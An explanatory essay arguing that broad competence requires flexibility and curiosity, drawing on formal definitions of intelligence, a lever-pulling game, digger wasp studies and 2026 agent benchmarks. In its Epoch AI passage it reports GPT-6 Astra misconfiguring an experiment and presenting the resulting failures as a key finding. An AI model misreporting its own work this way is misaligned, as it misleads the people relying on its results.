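# Flexibility and curiosity as requirements for general competence

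## The argument and the background it needs

Some researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy think general competence requires flexibility and curiosity. General competence means performing well across many domains, including ones for which nobody specifically prepared the system. A flexible system responds to new information by changing its behaviour in ways that improve its results. Curiosity can mean anything from delight in finding things out to a mere readiness to investigate, and part of the dispute is over which kind a competent system needs. The claim covers people and animals as well as machines. It now matters in practice because of neural networks, the programs behind today's language models. Developers usually stop altering a network before anyone uses it, which raises the question of how flexible it can be.

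### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. A system competent in many domains will meet situations that nothing prepared it for.
2. To do well there, it must alter its behaviour in response to new information.
3. Not all of that information arrives unasked, so the system must seek it.
4. Seeking information before its use is apparent takes some form of curiosity.

A bookkeeper in her first month at an unfamiliar office knows bookkeeping, but no course covered this firm's approval rules, its half-abandoned filing system or the people who ignore email (premise 1). At her last job the finance director signed every invoice, so she sends the first batch to the director here, who returns it with a note saying that department heads sign invoices. Premise 2 requires her to send invoices to the department heads from then on. Her knowledge of bookkeeping will not help her much if she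 keeps sending them to the director.

She received the note without any effort, but she will have to seek out other facts. Nobody thinks to mention that the payment system closes at noon on the last Friday of the month, because everybody else has known it for years, and she finds out in time only if she asks or checks (premise 3). In that case she at least knows what she is looking for, whereas premise 4 concerns less directed inquiry. On a slow afternoon she reads through old supplier files with no particular question in mind, and learns that one supplier once billed the firm twice for the same delivery. When the supplier does so again four months later, she catches it.

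Different writers support different premises. The forum entry *general intelligence* includes premise 1 in the concept itself, describing an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as able to learn many domains, including ones "it had no inkling of when it was switched on". For premise 3, Peterson (2021) lists discovering changes in the environment among the things curiosity does for a learning animal. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019) supports premise 4 in a footnote to *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He writes that children, often out of curiosity, play games and learn things that have no bearing on any decision they have yet had to make, and that this prepares them for later. A ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get the most candy would cope badly with new situations.

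Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, state the reasoning most bluntly in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument is that knowledge sometimes proves valuable in ways no one could foresee, so creatures that took no delight in learning would miss it, which is probably why animals evolved curiosity. They present this as something a person might reasonably argue, but they do not think it holds for every kind of mind.

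The first two premises, if true, establish that general competence requires flexibility, and they could hold even in a world where every useful fact was supplied without anyone having to look for it. The case for curiosity needs all four premises. Critics object to each of them. For example, broad enough preparation might leave few surprises, and the bookkeeper might read old files because it seems useful, without enjoying it.

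### Two meanings of general competence

How much the argument has to prove depends on what general competence means. It can mean how wide a range of things a system can do, or how efficiently it learns new skills. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort definitions of AGI in this way, by whether they concern systems that can do tasks out of the box or systems that can learn to do them. They criticize people for conflating the two when they call humans general.

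The best-known definition by breadth comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who boiled a long list of psychologists' definitions down to one phrase: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact they borrowed the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that deals with learning from reward. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent sends back an action. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's score is then

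$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, $\mu$ is one of those environments, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The score is a weighted sum of the expected rewards, and each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Some weighting of this kind is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot have equal shares. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects that justification. Since no program can compute $K$ exactly, the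 formula defines intelligence but cannot serve directly as a test.

The measure ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A much higher score goes to a crude learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked, takes the best one 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise.

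The formula has no term for learning, though. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time and either other guess a quarter of the time, so a player who always says "one" and never looks at the results plays perfectly. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up on 81% of tosses and a single head on 18%, and a player who keeps count will soon overtake one who does not. Flexibility helps when the player does not know in advance how the coins are weighted. The step from premise 1 to premise 2 therefore depends on the player's ignorance, which is not part of the definition of breadth.

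The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter say they would not care how such a machine worked if it did well across a wide range of environments, which is an odd consequence of judging by results alone. The table is a weaker counterexample to premise 2 than it looks. An agent in their framework chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far, so a high-scoring table would have to list different actions for different histories. Its behaviour would shift with the evidence even though its entries never changed, so it would be flexible by a definition based only on behaviour.

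No one could build the table. Goldfeder and colleagues use limits of this sort to argue for adaptation. They reason that a finite amount of energy spread over unlimited tasks leaves almost none for each, so a system that performs every task well from the start is not feasible. This argument is persuasive for unlimited tasks but less so for a long, finite list, such as the jobs people do for pay.

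Chollet starts from the other meaning. Skill, he argues, is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can "buy" it, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying endless training data. His example is OpenAI Five, a system that played 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. He therefore defines intelligence as a rate, the skill a system gains relative to what it started with and what it has experienced:

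$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \cdot \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

The average runs over the tasks $T$ in some chosen scope. $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value of solving it. The sum covers the courses of training $C$ that bring the system up to that level, each with its probability $p_C$. The denominator contains the system's priors, $P_T$, the share of the solution already present at the start, and its experience, $E_{T,C}$, the relevant new information it received in training. The numerator contains generalization difficulty, $GD_{T,C}$, which is how much of the solution remains to be worked out, given what the system began with and the simplest program that would have handled the training situations perfectly. A machine with the answers built in has almost nothing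 left to work out, so it scores close to zero however well it performs.

Chollet concludes that intelligence "must involve learning and adaptation", which follows from his definition. Under that definition, premise 2 needs no evidence, but it also cannot show that a machine that never learns would do badly at anything. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) treats the two meanings of intelligence as a stock and a flow. A deployed system that has stopped learning has zero acquisition efficiency until it resumes, but it does not have zero intelligence. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), definitions by performance can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while definitions like Chollet's can shrink to aptitude for the one class of abstract puzzle in his own benchmark.

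Some writers hold both meanings at once. In *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019), Shevlin, Vold and colleagues described general intelligence as the ability to bring the same core set of mental resources to many different tasks, and took its key features to be "learning and flexibility". On their account, a human is more intelligent than AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, because the human can apply those resources to a vastly broader set of tasks, not because of faster processing or better arithmetic. They consider bees and crows intelligent for the same reason. Their verdict that artificial systems fell far short of many animals applies to the systems of 2019, but their conceptual claim has aged better. They say that their notion aligns well with Legg and Hutter's. It does match the prose of *Universal Intelligence*, where intelligence seems to be the ability "to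 adapt and learn as quickly as possible", but the formula in that paper counts only reward.

General competence, understood as good performance across many domains, is defined by breadth. Under this definition, the claim that general competence requires flexibility is empirical and could turn out false. Neural networks are the obvious place to test it.

### How a neural network learns and acts

A neural network is a very large arithmetic function. It takes in numbers that encode an input, such as text, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces numbers that encode an output. The numbers it multiplies by are adjustable and are called weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion of them.

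Training sets the weights, which start out random. A training program shows the network a passage of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every piece of a word). The program compares these probabilities with the actual next word. It works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have made that word more probable, and adjusts all the weights a little accordingly. It repeats this process over an enormous quantity of text. A network cannot predict text accurately without learning a good deal else. Lampinen notes in *Flexibility in Neural Network Models* that a sufficiently accurate model would need arithmetic to continue "Forty-five plus sixty-two is", and some French to continue a sentence about how to say something in French.

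Developers of language models now commonly follow training on text with reinforcement learning, which requires no text to copy. The network tries something, a reward scores the result, and the training program adjusts the weights to make whatever led to high scores more probable. Such a learner has to explore, which means taking some actions whose results are uncertain, or it will never discover better ones. The simple table-based program that ranked above Deep Blue explored by acting at random one time in ten.

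Developers usually fix a model's weights when training ends, and everyone who uses the model gets the same ones. After that, new information can reach the model only through its context, the text and observations it has when it produces its next output. A model may still do better because of what its context contains, which researchers call in-context learning. Training can target this directly. Lampinen describes networks that practise on many small tasks, each with only a few examples, until they can pick up a new task from a few examples too. Chollet counts the training procedure as the intelligent system and the finished network as its product, a "skill program", but he allows that product a working memory and some ability to adapt within its task.

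A language model by itself only turns a context into more text. An agent is a model that acts in an environment over many steps and receives the result of each action. To turn a language model into an agent, developers wrap it in software called a harness. The harness puts the task and a list of possible actions into the context. The model writes out the action it selects, such as opening a file. The harness then opens the file and adds its contents to the context, and the model writes its next step from there. The harness also determines what the agent keeps when the context fills up or a session ends, and whether it can save notes for later.

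If such an agent had the bookkeeper's job, the returned invoices would enter its context, and it might well send the next batch to the department heads without any change to its weights. It would learn of the Friday deadline only if it asked or opened the right file. If the harness cleared the context overnight and kept no notes, the agent would send the next morning's invoices to the finance director again.

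## Flexibility: what it is and whether broad competence requires it

Premise 2 is about what a system does after it learns something, so flexibility has to be a feature of behaviour over time. Reinforcement learning researchers describe such behaviour with a policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) defines a policy as a map from finite histories to actions. A history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. For each history, the policy determines what the agent does next, or how probable each action is if the agent acts partly at random.

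A policy is flexible if the agent's actions depend on what it has observed, and if that dependence improves its results. The natural comparison is with a plan that the agent carries out whatever happens. Under this definition, flexibility comes in degrees, and a system can be flexible about one thing and rigid about another. For example, a bookkeeper may change her routine as soon as she gets a note about the invoices, but still spend months emailing people who never read their email.

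### Ten levers

A small game shows how useful flexibility can be. A machine has ten levers. One gives a reward of 1 on every pull, and the others give nothing. The player has 20 pulls and doesn't know which lever is the rewarding one.

Suppose first that she ignores the results. Whatever she does, each pull has one chance in ten of landing on the good lever, so 20 pulls earn her 2 on average. She can pull lever 3 twenty times, go along the row twice or choose by drawing lots, and the average stays the same. (Pulling lever 3 every time is only a bigger gamble, which brings in 20 one time in ten and nothing otherwise.)

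Now suppose she tries the levers in turn until one pays, and then stays with it. If the good lever is the $k$th one she tries, she wins on pull $k$ and on every later pull, which makes $21-k$ wins. The good lever is equally likely to be in any of the ten places, so her average is

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}(21-k) = 15.5$$

No player can do better without advance information about the levers, because searching for the good one uses up pulls. A player who knew the good lever from the start would earn 20.

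Random variation does not raise a player's average in this game. A player who chooses by drawing lots changes her behaviour constantly but still averages 2, because the changes don't depend on the results. Breadth of skill does not help either. A chess champion who speaks nine languages averages 2 if she ignores the levers, while a program that can only find the good lever averages 15.5. Breadth and flexibility may well go together in animals, but a machine could have either alone.

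Giving way to pressure is harder to tell from flexibility. Suppose the player has found that lever 7 pays, and a bystander insists that lever 4 is the lucky one. If she gives in, she has changed her behaviour in response to something new, but the change leaves her 1 worse off on every pull. The same advice would have been worth taking before her first pull if the bystander had watched the previous player win. An observer therefore learns little from a single change of mind, and needs to judge whether a habit of listening to bystanders improves her results over all the occasions when they offer advice.

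### A wasp, a thermostat and a table

For decades, the standard example of inflexible behaviour in cognitive science was a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes inside as if to inspect the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in to check again. In the usual version of the story, from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, this once happened forty times in a row. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless routine that looks intelligent.

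Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, reviewed the original reports and found mixed results from the beginning. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who first described the experiment in 1879, got forty repetitions from one wasp. But when he tried it on another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few rounds. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested one wasp on several days, and each time she abandoned the routine after four to seven rounds. In the most careful test, published by Jane Brockmann in 1985, the experimenter moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit to the end. Ten stopped repeating it and took the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

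By the definition above, the ten wasps that broke the loop were flexible, though slow, in responding to the moved prey. It is less clear that the other twelve were inflexible, because flexibility requires an improvement in results and skipping the visit may not bring one. Brockmann thought the repeated visits were almost certainly adaptive, since prey can easily get stuck in the nest when a wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner observed in 1959 that some digger wasps use the trip inside to turn round, so for them the visit is part of getting the prey in.

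The experiment also covers a very small part of what these insects do. A 1941 study by Baerends, which Keijzer calls a classic, examined a related species that feeds several nests over the same few days. The wasp inspects each nest, and the number of caterpillars she then brings, sometimes as late as the next day, depends on what she found there. Two such wasps could look at the same patch of ground and act differently because of what each had seen the day before.

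A thermostat cannot do this. It counts as flexible about temperature, because its behaviour depends on what it measures and it keeps a room more comfortable than a heater on a timer would, but its flexibility ends there. It has what Cifuentes calls a markovian policy, in which the action depends only on the latest state. At 17 degrees it switches on the heating, whatever happened earlier. If an electrician connects it to the air conditioning by mistake, it will keep calling for heat however cold the room gets.

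Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, reserve the word "agent" for systems that choose actions to achieve some outcome and would change their behaviour if they knew that the consequences of their actions had changed. Their example is a firm that adjusts its prices when supply and demand shift. A thermostat does not meet this standard. Premise 2 requires this kind of flexibility. The bookkeeper got into trouble because sending invoices to the finance director, which had worked at her last office, had a different effect at this one.

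The machine that looks up every reply in a table is the hardest of the three cases, because it seems completely rigid and yet behaves well. Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers write out every conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It narrows the search after each further sentence from the interrogator. Block thought all the intelligence belonged to the programmers, and that the machine itself had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

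Other philosophers dispute this. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) replied that the table might be an optimised version of a program that models a human mind. An automatic process could convert such a program into a table, and anyone who would call the program intelligent should then call the table intelligent too. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but holds that its linguistic behaviour is enough to show this, whatever goes on inside it. Premise 2 does not depend on who is right, because it concerns doing well, and for an hour the machine does as well as the person it imitates. If the interrogator mentions early on that she is a vet and asks for career advice forty minutes later, the table contains a reply that takes her job into account.

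In the lever game, each of the 20 pulls combines one of ten levers with one of two results, so such a table would have to cover $20^{20}$ possible records of a whole game, or about $10^{26}$. Writing down a billion of them every second would take more than three billion years. The finished table would earn 15.5 on average, exactly as much as the rule "try the levers in turn and stay with the one that pays". McDermott points out that such tables can be shorter, because the machine's own moves follow from its inputs and can be left out of the entries. The lever table would then need one entry for each sequence of wins and losses before a pull, about a million in all.

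The giant table, the shorter table and the one-sentence rule produce the same behaviour, so they are equally flexible, even though none of them changes during the game. Premise 2 therefore constrains how a system behaves but doesn't require its weights to change. A network with fixed weights computes one unchanging function, just as the table does, and it could in principle earn 15.5 if its context contains the results so far. Experiments are needed to show how well actual networks use their context.

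However, a fixed function can respond only to the history it receives. If a harness deletes the record after ten pulls, the network has to start its search again, and its average falls from 15.5 to 11.

### The objection from broad training

The most serious objection to premise 2 is that flexibility makes up for ignorance, which a good enough education might remove beforehand. A bookkeeper who had worked in four hundred offices would find little to surprise her in the next one, and a neural network can train on records from far more offices than that.

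Richer training makes new situations easier to handle. Lampinen describes a 2020 experiment in which he and his colleagues trained networks to follow instructions such as "get the red horse", then tested them on combinations of colour and object that were not in the training, such as purple horses. One network controlled an agent that walked up to the object it chose, and it handled the new combinations perfectly. Another network got the same instructions but only picked between two objects in a still image. It did better than chance but far from perfectly. The objection to requiring flexibility is that if training were broad enough, no situation would be new, so a system could be good at everything without adapting.

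This seriously weakens premise 1, which refers to situations that nothing prepared the system for. But a system can be ready for every kind of situation without knowing which kind it is in. A player who has practised on a million lever machines knows that exactly one lever pays and that it always pays. On a new machine, her first pull still has a one in ten chance of paying, and if she ignores the results she still earns 2 on average. Practice can teach her the strategy that earns 15.5, but that strategy is itself flexible.

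Facts specific to one user or workplace are like the good lever. In some of the four hundred offices the finance director signed the invoices, and in others the department heads did. Seeing more offices would give the bookkeeper a better idea of how common each arrangement is, but she still wouldn't know who signs in this one. The argument therefore needs only a weaker first premise, that the right action sometimes depends on facts the system lacks at the start.

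The weaker premise shows only that a competent system must use evidence to choose the right response, and all of those responses could be ones it practised in training. Some situations also require the response to be new. One of the wasps in Teschner's study had her burrow on a steep slope, and six times the caterpillar slid away before she could turn round and grab it. On the seventh attempt she took hold of it by the middle, dragged it above the hole, braked it with her legs while she turned, and drew it in.

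Rare cases are one reason to think that general competence requires this kind of invention too. If a system handles a thousand requests a day and one in a thousand resembles nothing in its training, it gets about one such request a day. Failing all of these requests would lower its average score by only a tenth of a percentage point. But the average is a poor measure of competence if a single failure can do serious harm, such as paying a new type of forged invoice and emptying the company's account.

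Environments also change after training ends. Block considered what would happen if somebody asked his machine about the latest events in the Middle East. He replied that the programmers could make it imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for twenty-five years, or could reprogram it from time to time. A machine without current information would be little use in an accounts department. Periodic reprogramming is more promising, and developers do something similar when they retrain a model, but then the developers do the adapting and the system falls behind between updates. Retraining can keep a system current with tax law, but not with a payment deadline that moved yesterday. The system has to respond to that change itself, whether it discovers the change or somebody tells it.

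### What the theorems prove

Two results from Google DeepMind seem at first to prove premise 2. In the earlier one, Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision. Its payoff depends on the decision and on variables in the environment that influence one another. A causal model of the environment records which variables influence which, and how strongly. An outside intervention then changes the environment, for instance by fixing the value of one variable. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain.

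Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. She has to judge which of them are at high risk without experimenting on them. To do well, she needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

Richens and Everitt prove that this holds generally. If an agent makes the best decision after every change of this local kind, including random mixtures of changes, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences its payoff. If the agent falls slightly short of the best decisions, the reconstruction is approximate, and the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The result covers almost all decision problems in which the decision does not alter the variables that determine the payoff and the best policy is not the same in every environment.

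The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose that listing a patient as high-risk gains 1 unit if the patient comes from the old ward and loses an unknown amount $x$ if the patient comes from the new one. An observer tells the doctor that the patient has probability $p$ of coming from the new ward and asks her to decide. She should stop listing the patient as high-risk once $px$ exceeds $1-p$, so if she switches at $p = 1/4$, then $x$ must be 3. With enough questions of this sort, the observer can work out the whole model from her choices.

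The theorem gives premise 2 less support than it seems to. If the best policy differs between environments, an agent that does well in all of them must obviously change its behavior between them. Richens and Everitt add an account of the knowledge this flexibility requires. Their doctor also illustrates the point about weights, since she learned everything she needed beforehand and adapts without further training. The requirement that the agent cope with every local change is demanding, and they expect an agent that copes with fewer to reveal a less complete model. They did not think the restriction to decisions that leave the environment alone was essential, and a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) removes it, judging by its title.

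Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn from changes in the environment to changes of goal. Their agent receives goals that consist of up to $n$ steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. It succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, it sees the state completely, and the rules never change. Let $P$ be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

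$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

To estimate $P$, the observer gives the agent goals that amount to bets. For example, the agent's first move might commit it to betting either that the action will lead to that state at most 30 times in 100 tries or that it will do so more often. A competent agent picks the more likely option. By varying the number 30 and watching where the agent switches, the observer learns roughly what $P$ is.

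The bound gets tighter as the goals get longer, but it is loose for rare events. For an agent that handles goals of up to 101 steps with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 for an event with probability one half. For an event with probability one in a thousand, the error can be almost five times the probability, so an agent can be very competent by this standard and still be badly wrong about something rare. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that pursues only goals it must reach on the next step need not have learned any model.

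Richens and colleagues present the theorem as an answer to whether flexible behaviour requires a model of the world, but by flexibility they mean the ability to pursue many goals, which is closer to breadth. In their setting the rules stay the same and nothing is hidden, so an agent could learn the rules in training and never need to learn another fact. The theorem does not cover the lever game, because the player cannot see which lever is good. If she could, she would have nothing to find out. Cifuentes extended the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that act partly at random, but the conclusion still concerns what the agent knows about its environment. Richens and colleagues come closest to premise 2 in their discussion, where they argue that some learning during use will be necessary wherever a good enough model cannot be learned in advance, but they do not prove this separately.

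Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closer to proving premise 2 itself. His agent sees only part of its environment and makes bets on what will follow from a course of action. It has a memory, which may or may not preserve the differences between one history and another. Consider two histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each of which would win with probability at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it must bet the same way after both, and it will tend to be wrong after one of them. Let $q$ be the probability that a pair of histories and a bet, drawn at random from the agent's tasks, is of this kind. Nayebi proves that the agent's average loss, as a share of the best achievable success rate, is at least

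$$\frac{q}{2}\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

If every pair is of this kind and the right bet wins nine times in ten, then $q = 1$, $\gamma = 0.4$ and the loss is at least 44%, because an agent that bets the same way after both histories wins half the time on average when it could have won 90% of the time. Nayebi applies the same reasoning to environments that switch between regimes. An agent whose memory does not register the switch loses in the same way whenever the switch reverses the right bet.

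The theorem covers agents that bet at random as well as those that always bet the same way. It requires a memory that keeps the relevant histories apart, but no change to the agent's weights. How much the agent needs this memory depends on $q$. If its tasks never include two histories that look alike but call for different actions, $q$ is zero and the agent can ignore its past without doing worse. A bookkeeper who moves between firms meets such pairs constantly, because the same kind of invoice needs a different person's signature at each firm.

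## How well current networks change their behaviour

A network can use new information only while that information is stored somewhere. Information in the context lasts until the harness clears it. Notes in a file can last for months, but they help only if they are still correct and the network rereads them. A change to the weights needs no rereading, but it can damage other things the network has learned. Much of the evidence on this became outdated quickly because developers replaced their best models several times during 2026.

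### Learning from the context

Suppose a language model has to continue the text "3 → 9, 5 → 25, 4 →". The network represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers. In each layer, a step called attention compares the list at the current position with the lists at earlier positions, and adds information from the ones that match best. The weights determine what counts as a match and what information is added. By the last layers, the list at the final arrow can reflect that 9 is the square of 3 and 25 the square of 5, and the network gives 16 a high probability. If the text were "3 → 9, 5 → 15, 4 →", the network would give 12 a high probability instead, using the same weights.

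Researchers at Anthropic described one simple mechanism of this sort in 2022 and called it an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever came next. If a story has introduced a character called Ottoline Brack, the network will predict "Brack" the next time it reaches "Ottoline", even if the name never appeared in its training data.

Nobody writes these mechanisms into a network. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that they come from the structure of ordinary text. A document has a topic, a style and a purpose that stay roughly constant, so a network that predicts its words well has to work out what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues called this hidden factor a concept, and described in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference, which means that the network behaves as if it were weighing up the possible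 concepts by the rules of probability. Its predictive distribution, the probability it gives to each possible output $y$ after the context $x$, is then

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid c, x)\, p(c \mid x)\, dc, \qquad p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c)$$

Here $c$ is a concept, $p(c)$ is how common it was in training, $p(x \mid c)$ is how well it fits the context, and $p(y \mid c, x)$ is what it predicts will come next. The network's prediction is an average over all the concepts, weighted by how common each was in training and how well it fits the context.

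For the text with the arrows, suppose that training has led the network to assign a 60% probability to tripling and 40% to squaring, and that each rule gives its own answer 99% of the time and the other rule's answer otherwise. The pair 3 → 9 fits both rules equally well, so it doesn't change these probabilities. The pair 5 → 25 is 99 times as probable under squaring, which raises the odds for squaring from 2 to 3 to 66 to 1. This one example should therefore raise the probability that the network continues "4 →" with 16 from about 40% to about 98%, without any change to the weights.

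Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an ideal predictor would learn from examples like this, and small networks they trained on artificial text did so too. Large language models only approximate the ideal, but the formula still shows what good adaptation would look like.

It also shows why a change of rule can be hard to follow. As it stands, the example assumes that a single rule produced the whole context. After ten pairs that only squaring fits, a learner with this assumption would need ten pairs that only tripling fits just to get back to where it began. A learner that expects the rule to switch one time in twenty does far better. When the first contrary pair arrives, the odds that the rule has switched are

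$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.99}{0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 5.2$$

so a single surprise is enough to make the new rule the better bet. How fast a Bayesian learner adapts depends on how much change it expects, and a language model has to get that expectation from its training or from its instructions.

### Clinging to an old rule

Psychologists have used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test since the 1940s to study how people respond when a rule changes. The person taking the test sorts cards whose symbols vary in colour, shape and number. She isn't told the rule, only whether each choice was right. Once she has worked out, say, that colour matters, the tester switches to shape without telling her. She may keep sorting by colour even though the tester keeps saying "wrong". People also make the opposite mistake and abandon a rule that still works.

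In a 2025 study, Hao, Alexandre and Yu gave the card test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the cards came as text and the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models did at least as well as people. The results depended heavily on both conditions. Developers have long since replaced all three models. The test is also famous, so a model may recognise it and predict the switch.

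Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, built the same problem into an office task. An agent had to schedule meetings using three groups of tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at any time, and the others returned only a failure message. Group A worked for the first 15 turns, then group B worked until turn 40. Ye then copied the session and continued it in three ways: B kept working, A started working again, or C worked for the first time. The agent got no notice of any change. The harness kept the full history in the context, so the agent could always see its past failures.

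Ye ran this 16 times with each of four models in the summer of 2026. These are the shares of turns after turn 40 in which the agent completed the task:

| Model | B still works | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models did worst when the group that worked was one that had never worked before. An agent could find the right group within a turn or two by trying the groups one after another and staying with the one that worked, as the best player does with the ten levers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made no call to the right group on more than half of its 25 turns.

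GPT-5.5 did better partly by hedging. After group C began to work, it called all three groups on about half of its turns, even though the other two kept failing. The test did not penalise extra calls, so this helped, but a company that pays for each call might prefer an agent that learns which group to use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead tended to settle on one group early in a session and stay there, which worked almost perfectly if the group was right and failed almost completely if it was wrong. Ye cautions that returning to a failing group shows clinging only if the agent had settled on that group before, and some agents may never have settled on any group.

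The descriptions of the tools also affected which ones the models called. In further tests on other kinds of work, Ye described the groups either as parts of one service or as rival providers, without hinting at which group worked. With cloud storage, GPT-5.5 called all five groups on every turn when they were described as parts of one service, but only about one per turn when they were described as rivals. Gemini also narrowed its choice when the groups were described as rivals, but it settled on a group that didn't work.

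Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. To measure the effect, Ye took the share of calls that went to the working group after each change, $s_k$, and multiplied these shares together:

$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

An agent that sends 80% of its calls to the right group after each of two changes scores 0.64. The instruction to expect changes raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. It hardly affected MiMo-V2.5, which went from 0.13 to 0.15, or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which went from 0.25 to 0.32. With the instruction, the two stronger models could evidently follow the evidence in their context. The weaker two had some other problem, which Ye suspects only further training would fix.

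These numbers describe the middle of 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some evidence about later models comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. It tested six models on 11 tasks from the work of its own staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees.

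That score covers many abilities that have little to do with flexibility, but two of the failures are directly relevant to it. Fable 5.1 received many examples of the organisation's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart in a different spirit. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when it should have raised the limit and rerun the experiment. Hong and colleagues found that models were generally weaker at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined work such as coding. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, though a model can miss it for many reasons besides rigidity.

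### Giving up a sound belief

An agent that changed its mind at every opportunity would never cling to an old rule, but it would also abandon correct answers. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether models can tell when to change an answer. In their simplest task, a model has to pick the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. For example, candidate A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The model picks B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still the right answer because it has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

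All ten models that Park and colleagues tested got the first question right. After the withdrawal, they answered correctly 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. A system that automatically dropped B and chose the best remaining option would score 100% and 0%. The models performed about halfway between that system and one that reconsidered properly.

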